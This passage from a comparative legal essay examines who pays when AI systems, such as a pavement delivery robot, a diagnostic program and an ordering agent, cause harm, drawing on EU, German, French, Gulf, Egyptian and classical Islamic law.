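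The new directive lists software as a product, a classification lawyers had disputed for decades. According to slides on the German bill from BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, products include AI systems and cloud software but not bare source code or the mere content of files, such as e-books. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, classed the chatbot in its case as a service and so did not go on to consider product liability.

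**Who is liable.** The victim can claim from the manufacturer of the product and from the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the robot's program. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, from the firm that stored and dispatched the product. If no such firm in the EU can be found, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

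The operator is not on this list unless it built the robot for its own use or substantially modified it outside the maker's control, perhaps by retraining the program to take routes the maker never assessed. Even then, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not modify.

**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that legislation requires. Pedestrians, for example, are surely entitled to expect that a robot will not swerve into them for no reason. Among other things, the court considers the instructions, foreseeable use, the product's ability to go on learning after sale, and the effect of other products connected to it. A robot that behaved well when it left the factory can therefore be defective if it later learned to turn corners too close to people.

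The program that reads scans is harder to judge because, as with custody, a miss may be part of its normal performance. The patient can point out that the court must also consider the failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", which describes a smoke alarm and arguably this program. But a court that found a defect in every miss would hold the program to a standard no doctor meets. A better program released later does not by itself make the old one defective.

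Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the cause was software, a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a manufacturer that can still update a robot in its fifth year is liable for defective code it sends that year and for failing to send a patch needed for safety. The directive can thus make the developer liable, which animal law does not do.

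**Evidence.** Once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. The court can also require the evidence in a form that people can understand, so the maker may not be able to hand over only raw logs. The court can make the same kind of order against the claimant.

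**Presumptions.** The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

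A robot that runs into somebody on a clear pavement has obviously malfunctioned, so the presumption for obvious malfunctions applies. A German pedestrian who has no claim against a careful operator therefore has a good claim against the maker, and does not have to explain how the program works. The maker could rebut the presumption by showing from the logs that the robot was avoiding a child.

The maker can also raise the development-risk defence, which applies if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Makers of learning systems will probably raise it often. It should rarely succeed for a swerve, because testing might have revealed the system's tendency to swerve even if nobody could have predicted the particular swerve.

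The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction of data. *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, a Dutch news site, 2026) gives the example of a faulty product that wipes the photographs from a hard disk. The directive removes the old 500-euro threshold for property damage, and contract terms cannot exclude or limit the liability.

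The directive excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property the victim uses exclusively for work, and to data he uses professionally. If the robot also crushed the pedestrian's own phone, worth 800, and a laptop he used only for his job, worth 1,500, he could claim for the phone but not the laptop. Only natural persons, or those who take over a natural person's claim, can claim under the directive. Financial loss alone does not count as damage, so the supplier who shipped 990 unwanted units cannot recover anything under it.

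A third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability. So if somebody hacks a robot with defective security, the pedestrian can claim the full 40,000 from the maker even if the police never find the hacker.

### Which states are ready

The directive binds governments and takes effect through national statutes. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished implementing it. Twelve states had drafts, and seven more, including France and Austria, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Germany has since finished. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an article on an Austrian business blog, reports that the Bundestag passed its act on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft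 on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Other states may have finished during the autumn.

While a state is late in putting the directive into national law, the pedestrian cannot sue the maker under the directive itself, because directives do not create duties between private persons. He has to rely on the old national rules, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

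The national statutes will also differ. States may keep existing rules that deny makers the development-risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft denies it, while Germany, Denmark and several others retain it. This difference could decide the case for a victim of a system that fails in a wholly new way.

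### Product liability in Egypt and the Emirates

Article 67 of Egypt's 1999 commercial code makes the producer and the distributor liable to anyone a product injures, if the victim proves that a defect caused the harm. This resembles the European rule, and the pedestrian needs no contract with either firm. But the article defines a defective product partly by whether its makers took enough care, in designing, making or presenting it, to prevent the harm or warn of it. A maker with good records can therefore argue that there was no defect. The article also does not presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions. An Egyptian pedestrian would do better to sue the operator as custodian under article 178 of the civil code. Article 67 matters more for the missed tumour, where the custody rule fits badly.

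In the Emirates, a 2018 product safety law and a 2020 consumer protection law both put duties on suppliers. The consumer law protects people who obtain goods or services, which the pedestrian did not do. He would probably have to sue under the civil code, where the robot's owner is again easier to hold liable.

### Road traffic as a worked model

Legislators have already solved a version of the robot case for cars. The details differ, but under each of the following statutes the victim claims against someone close to the vehicle, and the question of who was to blame comes later.

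In Germany the keeper of a motor vehicle, roughly the person who runs it at his own expense, must compensate anyone injured by its operation. He escapes liability only in cases of force majeure, although the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation. Because the keeper must carry insurance, the victim can claim directly from the insurer. If someone used the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper's fault made the use possible. A court could treat a hacker the same way.

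The 2021 law on autonomous driving allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. It kept the keeper liable rather than shifting that liability to the manufacturer. A human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely must be available, and the keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too. The legislature doubled the cap on liability for personal injury from 5 million to 10 million euros per accident for injuries caused by an automated or autonomous driving function.

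Vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour are exempt from the keeper's liability, and this would cover nearly every pavement robot. Since 2021 the exemption no longer applies to a vehicle with an autonomous driving function, as the statute defines it, while it is driving itself. A pavement robot may well be a motor vehicle, since it moves by engine power and not on rails. To lose the exemption, however, it would also need the technical equipment that the statute prescribes for autonomous cars, and many robots will lack it. Because of the same exemption, people hit by e-scooters have had to prove fault. *Regelung für Schadensersatzansprüche bei Unfällen mit E-Rollern* (Hausding, 2026), a notice from the German parliament, describes a government bill to extend the keeper's liability to e-scooters, with a vote due on 9 July 2026. The reasons for the bill would apply equally to robots.

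France went further in its law of 5 July 1985. The statute applies whenever a motor vehicle is involved in a traffic accident, and neither the driver nor the custodian can rely on force majeure or a third party's act. An injured pedestrian loses his claim only if he committed an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Even such a fault does not bar a claim by a child under 16 or a person over 70, unless they deliberately sought the injury. The insurer normally has eight months to make an offer. French judges have applied the statute to a ride-on lawnmower, so they might also apply it to a delivery robot, although the lawnmower, unlike the robot, had a seat for a driver.

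The French ordinance of April 2021 on automated driving deals mainly with criminal responsibility, which it can move from the driver to the manufacturer while the system is in control. It leaves compensation to the 1985 law, so a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car claims from the vehicle's insurer, as they would if hit by an ordinary car.

Under Dubai's Law 9 of 2023, the operator, which is the firm licensed by the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority to run autonomous vehicles, must insure them and compensate for injuries and property damage they cause. It may then recover the compensation from whoever was responsible.

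| Statute | Who pays the victim first | What frees the payer | Who may be sued afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, keeper's liability | the keeper, through the insurer | force majeure | the maker; a supervisor at fault |
| France, 1985 | the insurer of the driver or custodian | an inexcusable fault of the pedestrian, if the sole cause | the maker; other drivers |
| Dubai, Law 9 of 2023 | the licensed operator | presumably an external cause under the civil code | whoever was responsible for the harm |

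The model works more because of the insurance than the theory. Each of these drafters placed liability on a person who is easy to trace through the car's number plate and whom the state can keep off the road if they are uninsured. In most places, neither condition yet holds for pavement robots, and programs that act online have no equivalent of a number plate.

### Whether strict liability suits AI

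The economist Steven Shavell set out the main safety argument for strict liability in 1980. Under a fault rule, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it has no reason to consider how much of the activity it carries on. If one of the five dangerous swerves in the fleet's 50,000 yearly trips injures someone at a cost of 40,000, accidents cost 0.80 a trip. If a delivery earns the operator 0.50 and customers will not pay more, the service does more harm than good, but a careful operator would keep running it under a fault rule. Under strict liability, the operator would raise its prices, pick quieter streets or stop.

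Strict liability also gives firms a reason to look for precautions that judges have not thought of. Suppose a better sensor costs 15,000 a year and halves the injuries. An operator that must compensate every injury saves 20,000 by fitting it. An operator under a fault rule saves nothing unless a court would find it at fault for leaving the sensor out, and courts are slow to learn about new sensors.

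The second argument for a strict rule is that victims settle their claims sooner and spend less on experts, because there is little to dispute except the injury and its cause.

The objection about innovation is strongest where the machine benefits the people it might harm. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with tumours, careful doctors find 900 and a hospital's system finds 950. If the hospital must pay 40,000 for each tumour the system misses, it owes 2 million for 50 misses. If it goes back to doctors alone, it owes nothing for their 100 misses, because careful doctors are not at fault. The rule would push the hospital towards the method that misses twice as many tumours. A legislator could avoid this by providing compensation for every miss, human or machine, but that decision would concern the whole health system and its public funds. The objection is much weaker for a pavement robot, because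 the pedestrian it hits gains little or nothing from it.

Evidence from medical devices suggests that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for medical devices fell in American states that limited doctors' liability, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer devices. Their second study found that inventors patented fewer implants after lawsuits increased the risk for firms that supplied the raw plastics. Those suppliers earned very little from implants and stopped selling plastics for them. A small developer whose component sits inside thousands of robots is in a similar position. The directive allows for this by upholding contracts in which the maker of the whole robot agrees not to reclaim its losses from a small software firm.

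German businesses have complained about the cost. *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), points to the end of liability ceilings, the duty to hand over evidence and the likelihood of more lawsuits. China's highest court chose fault-based liability partly because of the same concern. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a compromise, strict liability for operators of high-risk AI with a ceiling of 2 million euros for death and injury, but the Commission never took it up.

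On balance, strict liability seems right for machines that move among strangers, where the injured person had no say and the firm can insure. It is a poor rule for advice that a professional checks, at least while professionals are liable for their own mistakes only when they are at fault. The harm to innovation in pavement machines is easy to exaggerate. If paying 0.80 a trip would ruin a delivery service, the service was relying on pedestrians to bear the cost of its accidents.

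### The 40,000, from operator to maker

Suppose that a statute like the German one covers the robot, that the robot reached the market in January 2027, and that the operator's policy has an excess of 5,000, the part of each claim the operator bears itself. The pedestrian claims 40,000 from the insurer and has no further part in the case once it pays him in full. The insurer then collects the 5,000 from the operator.

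The insurer can then claim against the maker. The directive allows a claim by someone who has taken over the injured person's right, and national law will usually transfer that right to an operator or insurer that pays. The insurer can therefore use the presumption for obvious malfunctions. If it wins, it keeps 35,000 and returns 5,000 to the operator. The maker can then seek reimbursement from the software company if the fault was in the program.

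| What the court finds | Insurer | Operator | Maker | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defect | 35,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| defective brakes | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |
| defective program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| defective program from a small firm, with a waiver | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 0 |

The insurer may decide not to claim against the maker. If it has an even chance of recovering 40,000 but must spend an unrecoverable 15,000 on reading the program's logs, the claim is worth 5,000 on average. Claims become more worthwhile after ten identical swerves, because one expert report can serve all ten. Insurers and makers will probably agree on standard shares of the loss eventually, and these will affect the operator's premium.

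Without the statute on vehicles, a pedestrian in Germany would first have to sue the manufacturer himself. If the logs showed that the robot swerved to avoid a child, the presumption of defect would fail, and the pedestrian would pay the 40,000.

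## Acting on another's behalf: contracts and employees

The supplier in the order case has lost only money, so he normally has to rely on contract law. His claim depends on whether an order for 1,000 units counts as the trader's when the trader wanted only 10.

### Declarations of will

In civil law a contract consists of two matching declarations of will, an offer and an acceptance. A declaration of will is an act that shows others that a person wants a legal result, such as buying ten chairs. It can usually take any form. Article 33 of the Saudi code, as translated by the Council of Ministers' Bureau of Experts, accepts speech, writing, a recognisable sign or an exchange. Article 126 of the Emirati code adds any conduct that leaves no doubt about consent.

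An AI agent's order looks like any other declaration of will, even when the trader using the agent never saw the message and wanted something else. A court could conclude that the trader declared nothing. By that reasoning, though, a customer of an online shop might have no contract either, since usually no employee looks at an order before the website accepts it.

German judges avoid this problem by attributing the message to whoever uses the computer. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice heard a dispute about a flight booking. A traveller had typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name, and the airline's system had automatically confirmed the booking. The court held that a declaration comes from the company that uses the computer, and that the traveller's words meant what a human reader would take them to mean, however the software processed them. On this approach, a trader expresses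 his will by putting the agent to work, and the orders it sends are attributed to him.

### Representatives and messengers

The codes distinguish two ways of making a contract through another person. A representative decides for himself and declares the decision in the principal's name, while a messenger only delivers a decision the principal has already made. A five-year-old can be a messenger, but under German law a representative must be at least seven.

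The *Ottoman Majalla* makes the same distinction. Under article 1449 an agent stands in the principal's place for the act, while article 1450 describes a messenger as someone who passes on information without being a party to the matter. Under article 1455, a servant who buys goods from a merchant on his master's orders is an agent, but a servant sent to fetch goods his master has already bought is a messenger.

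The distinction between a representative and a messenger matters most when something goes wrong. Under article 89 of the Saudi code and article 141 of the Emirati code, a judge considers whether the representative was mistaken, but if a messenger was used, only the sender's state of mind counts. If the messenger garbles the message, the German code lets the sender cancel it, but the sender must compensate a recipient who reasonably relied on it.

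A stock system that a trader sets to order ten mugs whenever fewer than five remain is plainly a messenger, because he has made every decision in advance. An AI agent that he tells to restock for the holidays at a good price acts as a representative, because it chooses the supplier, the quantity and the price. The agent in the order case could be either. It was a messenger that garbled the message if the trader typed "10" and it sent "1,000", but a representative that made a bad decision if he asked for enough stock to last the month.

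In 2005 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a case in which software had garbled a price. An online shop's employee priced a laptop at 2,650 euros, but the software entered it in the shop's database at 245. A customer ordered it, and the system confirmed the sale. The court let the shop cancel the contract, comparing the software's error to a mistake in transmission. The comparison works because a person had chosen the right price. It doesn't work for an order of 1,000 units if the software agent worked out that quantity itself, because no person chose it.

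### Whether a representative must be a person

Article 1458 of the Majalla requires an agent to be of sound mind and perfect understanding, but he need not have reached puberty. The standard is low because the rights under the contract affect the principal and not the young agent. This rule can support Gunther Teubner's proposal to let software agents act as legal representatives. If a representative needs only to understand the deal, a good program may meet that standard better than many children do.

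Most Muslim jurists would reject the step. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026) studies automated transactions in Islamic banks and concludes that responsibility stays with accountable people or companies, because AI has no legal capacity. It also considers whether a contract made by a program can meet the requirements of agency, consent and intention. The Majalla is a further obstacle, because article 1451 makes agency a contract that the agent must accept and may refuse, and a program does neither in any legal sense.

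A more practical objection is that the law of representation relies on the representative having money. An agent who exceeds his instructions under the Majalla usually ends up owning what he bought and owing the price. A German representative without authority must normally perform the contract himself or pay damages. These rules protect the seller only if the representative can pay, which a program cannot do because it owns nothing.

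### The Saudi and Emirati rules

Articles 87 to 93 of the Saudi code and articles 139 to 145 of the Emirati code set out nearly the same rules on representation. ATB Legal lists the Emirati rules as a new general framework, since the old code dealt with representation only through the contract of agency.

- An agent's power comes from an agreement, a statute or a court, and he may not exceed it.
- A contract he makes in the principal's name, within his power, binds the principal directly.
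- If he does not disclose that he is acting for somebody else, he is normally the one bound.
- If neither he nor the other party knows that his power has ended, the contract still binds the principal.
- He may not contract with himself unless the principal authorises it.

Neither set of articles mentions software, but a judge could apply some of them by analogy. The rule against self-dealing would be useful if one company's AI agent both bought for the trader and sold for the supplier, since it could favour one of them without either noticing. The rule on mistakes would be hard to apply because it depends on the representative's state of mind, and software has no mind.

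The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* covers automated contracts directly. It defines an automated electronic medium as a system that works wholly or partly without a person intervening at the time. Under article 11, two such systems can make a valid contract if someone prepared and programmed them in advance for the purpose. This describes a stock system well, but it is less clear that it describes a general assistant that decides to buy something while handling another task.

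Article 11 also allows a contract between a system and a person, if the person knows or should know that the system will act automatically. The supplier in the order case saw an ordinary order and may not have known that it was automated. He can still rely on article 12, which treats a message as the trader's if it came from a medium programmed by the trader, or on his behalf, to operate automatically. The supplier may then treat the order as the one the trader meant to send, unless he knew or should have known of an error caused by a technical failure in transmission. That exception does not apply if the agent ordered the wrong quantity and the order was transmitted correctly.

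*Legal Challenges Related to Contractual Negotiations via AI Technologies*, which compares Egyptian and Emirati law, finds no explicit rules in either country on who is liable when an AI system makes errors in negotiation. It would hold the manufacturer, the programmer or the user liable under the general law, depending on the cause. The gap is narrower in the Emirates than this suggests, because the 2021 statute already attributes the message to the trader. However, the statute leaves open whether he can escape the contract afterwards.

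### The UNCITRAL model law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes that states can copy into their own law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote, recommended that states consider the model law favourably. It is not binding in a state until the legislature enacts it.

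Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the article attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

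In its official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that hosts the software is therefore not automatically the user, but the trader clearly is a user. The guide describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" so that nobody would infer that a system has a will.

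Attribution determines whose order it was, and other rules determine its legal consequences. Article 8, which states may leave out, covers unexpected actions. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the trader could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the trader did not expect it. Some of those involved in the drafting thought the article was unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with national contract law.

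They also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine acts, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and put into operation. Singapore's Court of Appeal, a common-law court, used a similar test in 2020, after a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. It asked what the programmer had known and found no ground for cancelling the trades. That test suits a program whose fallback price someone typed in, but is of little use when an agent arrives at a price nobody considered.

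### The order for 1,000 units

**Mistake.** Under article 57 of the Saudi code, a party can cancel a contract because of a mistake without which he would not have agreed. Article 58 limits this to cases where the other party made the same mistake, knew about it or could easily have discovered it. Article 162 of the Emirati code is similar. A trader who has bought 10 units a month for three years can therefore argue that an order for 1,000 should have made the supplier ask, but a new customer cannot.

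Even then, the trader remains bound by the contract he meant to make if the supplier is willing to perform it, so he must take 10 units if the supplier offers them. A separate rule covers obvious slips. If the order reads "1,000" but the total price matches 10 units, the contract stands and the error is corrected under article 165 of the Emirati code.

The supplier may also use software, in which case nobody could have noticed an error in the order. It would then be reasonable to ask what a person reading the order would have noticed, because a firm saves money when it stops reading its orders, and a simple check can flag one that is a hundred times the usual size.

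If the agent counts as a representative, the trader can argue that the agent exceeded its authority. Article 1479 of the Majalla gives the example of an agent told to buy a house for 10,000 piastres who pays more. The house belongs to the agent, and the principal owes nothing. Classical Hanafi jurists discussed a case closer to this one, in which an agent sent to buy ten pounds of meat for a dirham buys twenty for the same money. Abu Hanifa, the founder of the school, held that the principal had to take only ten pounds, for half a dirham. His two leading pupils held that the principal had to take all twenty, since he had lost nothing by it.

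When a trader disowns an order placed by a human agent, the supplier can still seek payment from the agent. An AI agent cannot pay, so the supplier bears the loss from the trader's choice of software, in which he had no part. The trader also gains a free advantage, because article 1453 lets him ratify the purchase later. If the units cost 20 each and the price rises to 25, he can ratify and make 4,950 on the 990 extra units. If the price falls to 15, he can disown the order.

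**Appearance of authority.** French law closes much of this gap. Under article 1156 of the French code, an act beyond a representative's powers does not bind the principal, unless the other party legitimately believed the representative had those powers, in particular because of what the principal said or did. A trader who connects an agent to his business account and lets it place orders for months has created that belief. The Saudi and Emirati articles on representation protect the other party more narrowly, when a power has ended without either side knowing. Hanafi jurists did protect outsiders from a master's private limits on a trading slave. An AI agent resembles that slave more than the free agent in having no property of its own.

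The table shows what the trader would owe on each approach, taking the supplier's packing and shipping costs as 2,000.

| Approach | The order looked normal | The supplier should have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Majalla, agent beyond his limits | nothing | nothing |
| France, appearance of authority | the price of 1,000 units | nothing |
| Saudi Arabia and Emirates, mistake | the price of 1,000 units | the price of 10, if the supplier agrees to that |
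| Germany, garbled message | 2,000 | nothing |
| Model law, with article 8 | the price of 1,000 units | nothing, if the trader could not have expected the order |

The French and Arab results seem right for most business dealings, because the trader can set a spending limit before the agent starts work, while the supplier cannot see the instructions. The German result is easier on a small trader, who pays for the supplier's wasted effort rather than for 990 units he cannot sell. Whoever bears the loss may try to recover it from the software company, but according to the comparative study of Egypt and the Emirates, contracts for AI systems sometimes exclude or cap the maker's liability.

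### Employers and subordinates

The codes also make one person liable for harm that another causes outside a contract. If a human courier carelessly rides into the pedestrian, the delivery firm pays. Under article 174 of Egypt's code, a principal is liable for an unlawful act that his subordinate commits in the course of his work or because of it. A person counts as a subordinate if the principal has actual power to supervise and direct him, even if the principal did not choose him. Article 129 of the Saudi code follows the same pattern and lets the employer recover from the subordinate afterwards.

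In the Emirates the old code only allowed a judge to make the employer pay, if he saw a reason to. Since 1 June 2026, under article 266 of the *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Promulgating the Civil Transactions Law*, the employer must pay. Article 267 gives him recourse against the subordinate. (Article 265 covers people who supervise children and others in need of supervision.)

Courts generally hold an employer liable only if a human subordinate did something wrong, because the employer's liability is secondary. The subordinate owes the victim compensation, and the law adds the employer as a second debtor who is more likely to have the money. A robot owes nothing, so there is no debt for the employer to share. The fault requirement also keeps employers from being liable for every accident at work. If the courier swerves to save a child and clips the pedestrian, he and his firm may both owe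 nothing.

The texts support this reading. Article 129 of the Saudi code refers to the subordinate's fault. The chapters on harmful acts in both the Saudi and the Emirati codes open by stating that they apply to acts by natural or legal persons, and a robot is neither. The obstacle is smaller in Emirati law, because article 266 requires only a harmful act, and under article 246 even a person without discernment must compensate for the harm they cause. An Emirati lawyer who wanted to treat the robot as a subordinate would have to show only that the law should count it as an actor, not that it was at fault.

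### Extending the rule to machines

The argument for extending the rule is that a firm should not owe less because it replaced a courier with a robot. The European Commission's expert group accepted this argument in 2019 and recommended that firms answer for autonomous technology as they would for a human helper when they use it in much the same way.

French law weakens the objection that the machine has no debt of its own. In 2000 the Cour de cassation heard a claim over a helicopter pilot who had sprayed weedkiller on rice fields in unsuitable weather, so that it drifted onto a neighbour's crops. The court held that an employee who stays within his assigned task is not personally liable to the victim. The employer then pays a debt that the employee does not owe. But the pilot's conduct still fell short of a human standard, and a court would need some standard for judging the machine's.

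The expert group proposed judging machines at first by the standard for human helpers. Once machines do better than people, they would be compared with similar technology on the market that the operator could be expected to use. The first standard is enough to decide the robot case. A courier who rode into somebody on a clear pavement for no reason would be careless, so the operator would owe the 40,000.

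The extension would matter more in the diagnosis case, where custody and product liability work badly. If the system missed a tumour that any careful radiologist would have seen on the scan, the hospital would pay as if a radiologist had missed it. The patient would not need to show that the software counts as a thing, or that the doctor was careless to trust it. The patient would get no compensation if careful radiologists would also have missed the tumour. Patients would therefore have the same rights whether a person or a program read the scan.

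The second standard produces odder results. Suppose careful doctors find 90 tumours in 100, the hospital's system finds 95 and a new system finds 98. A patient whose tumour only the new system would have found could claim, although a careful doctor would also have missed it. Hospitals would need time to buy better systems, and the judge would have to decide how long to allow them.

The same analogy would protect victims less under German law. Outside contract, a German employer avoids liability by proving that he chose and supervised the subordinate carefully. An operator with good maintenance records would probably succeed with the same defence.

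### The human deputy

The idea of a "human deputy" (*al-na'ib al-insani*) for a robot is best known from a theory the legal scholar Hammam al-Qusi set out in 2018. *Civil liability for damages from artificial intelligence* (Hassan, 2024) lists human representation among the modern foundations for robot liability, alongside the older ones of supervision and employment.

Al-Qusi drew the idea from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots. According to one of its recitals, existing rules cover cases where a robot's act can be traced to a "specific human agent", such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. He reads this as a new kind of relationship, because a robot that makes choices is no longer just a thing with a custodian, but is also not a person who could be a subordinate or a ward. The law therefore appoints a human to stand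 in for the robot and compensate its victims, either because his fault is proved or because he failed to manage the risk.

The theory has some practical appeal because it covers pure software as easily as robots, without requiring anyone to decide whether a program is legally a thing. It can also be used before any legislature creates electronic persons.

Critics object that representation needs two persons, and the robot is not a person. The theory also reverses the usual relationship, in which a guardian acts for a child and the child owes the debt, as with the newborn who owes the builder. Here the robot acts and the deputy owes the money. Representation also normally concerns contracts and other legal acts rather than accidents such as a collision on a pavement.

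The textual basis is weak too. In English, an "agent" can be a representative or simply someone who acts, and the recital almost certainly uses the word in the second sense. The recital also describes the law as it stood in 2017 and proposes nothing new. The Parliament's proposals on liability come later in the resolution, and they do not mention a deputy.

The theory is less useful to the pedestrian than the custody articles it was meant to replace. Article 178 of Egypt's code does not require him to prove that anyone could have foreseen the swerve. Under the recital, he would have to find which of four possible deputies could have foreseen and avoided it, and if none could, he would be left with the 40,000.

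## Compensation when no wrongdoer is found

Some schemes pay an injured person without establishing who was careless. Islamic law has had one since the seventh century. When someone kills by accident, the killer's relatives share the cost of compensating the victim's family. Modern states use insurers and public funds in a similar way, and several writers want such a scheme for AI.

### Blood money and the people who pay it

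Blood money (*diya*) is the sum Islamic law sets for a death or bodily injury. The traditional amount is 100 camels for a death and a fraction of that for an injury, such as half for a lost hand. If the death was accidental, the killer's *'aqila*, the group with a duty to support him, pays. *Takaful sebagai Alternatif kepada ‘Aqilah dalam Menjelaskan Pampasan kepada Pihak Ketiga* (Abdul Khalil, Ali and Abdullah, 2017) traces the word *'aqila* to the rope that hobbles a camel, because the payers used to tie the camels up outside the home of the victim's family.

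Before Islam this group was the tribe. Outsiders could join by an oath in which each side promised to avenge the other, inherit from him and pay his blood money. The Prophet kept the practice. In one case a woman hit her husband's other wife, who was pregnant, with a tent pole and killed her and the child. The Prophet ordered the killer's male relatives on her father's side to pay for the woman, and a smaller amount, worth five camels, for the child. They objected to paying for someone who had never eaten, drunk or cried, but he overruled them.

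Shafi'i jurists concluded that the group consists of these male relatives. The nearest pay first, and more distant branches contribute until the sum is complete. Women do not pay, even if they are rich. Hanafi jurists followed the caliph Umar, who had entered his soldiers on pay registers. A soldier's group was the men on his register, and their shares came out of their pay. Hanafi textbooks add that if the people of a trade support one another, the trade is the group. This rule is probably the best precedent for an industry fund, because these jurists looked for people who actually supported one another, whether or not they were related.

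On the prevailing Hanafi view, each member of the group paid at most four silver dirhams towards one death, spread over three years. The full sum was 10,000 dirhams, so it took at least 2,500 people to pay it.

The group paid only for death and injury, so a man who accidentally burned down a shop owed the whole loss himself. The schools also disagreed about whether the group paid for small injuries. Suppose compensation for a death is 300,000 riyals, the amount Saudi courts have used for accidental deaths since 2011, and a judge values the pedestrian's broken leg at 30,000. Hanafi jurists make the group pay for injuries valued at a twentieth of the full sum or more, here 15,000, so it would pay for the leg. Maliki and Hanbali jurists set the minimum at a third, here 100,000, so whoever caused the injury would pay. Shafi'i jurists set no minimum.

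### Deaths without a payer

If nobody knows who the killer was, the killer's relatives can't be asked to pay compensation. Jurists applied the rule that no Muslim's blood goes to waste. According to one report, a man died in a crush at the Kaaba, and Ali advised Umar to compensate his family from the public treasury.

The treasury rule is more useful for machines than the *'aqila* rule, which makes the offender's relatives pay but still requires an offender, even a blameless one such as a sleeper who rolls onto a child. In *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Jordan's fatwa department, Farhan (2025) asks who the offender is when a self-driving car kills somebody. He compares the machine to the whale in an old example, where one man throws another into the water and a whale swallows him. The thrower is liable because a whale cannot be, so Farhan holds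 the operator or the programmer responsible for compensation.

Comparing the operator of a robot to someone who throws a man into deep water is harsh on a careful operator, because throwing the man is wrong in itself and sending out a robot with a permit is not. Farhan also cites a maxim that favors the operator, which holds that harm done by an animal of its own accord creates no liability. If the operator is only an indirect cause and did nothing wrong, there is no offender, and so no group to pay on the offender's behalf. The treasury remains, but the classical cases about it concern deaths, so a pedestrian who survives with a bill of 40,000 might still get nothing.

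Iran has kept most of these rules. Under its penal code of 2013, the father, the sons and the other male relatives on the father's side pay for purely accidental killings, and for such injuries when the compensation is at least a twentieth of the full sum. If they cannot pay, the offender does, and if he cannot, the treasury does. The treasury also pays when the killer is unknown or the victim died in a crowd.

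In most other countries the paying group no longer exists, though Saudi and Emirati courts still award blood money. The group was failing in some places long before modern states replaced it. Al-Zahidi, a Hanafi jurist in thirteenth-century Khwarazm, in Central Asia, wrote that offenders there paid from their own property because the clans had weakened and the treasury had collapsed. He made an exception for villages and quarters where people still helped one another.

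### Cooperative insurance

Most jurists object to ordinary insurance because it involves interest and neither side knows what it will receive. Cooperative insurance (*takaful*) is the Islamic alternative. Members donate to a common fund that pays for their losses, and a company manages the fund. Article 967 of the Emirati code of 2025 regulates *takaful*. According to ATB Legal, the article treats each participant as insured and provides for investing the fund's money.

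Many contemporary scholars call takaful the modern *'aqila* because both depend on mutual help. Abdul Khalil and colleagues reject a strict analogy because it would carry over the old membership rules, including the requirement that members share a religion, and Malaysian takaful funds have both Muslim and non-Muslim members. They conclude that takaful is a substitute for the *'aqila* and can make its own rules. An AI fund needs the same freedom, or it could not pay for property damage such as the pedestrian's broken phone.

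Afridi, in *Recalibrating Takāful’s Compass to Mālikī Sources*, is more sceptical. Takaful is usually defended on the ground that Maliki law tolerates uncertainty in gifts, but she doubts that this tolerance extends to contributions people make in return for cover. She is also concerned that insurance may make people less careful because it sells them protection from the consequences of their acts, whereas the *'aqila* gave help as a social duty.

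### Medical accidents in France

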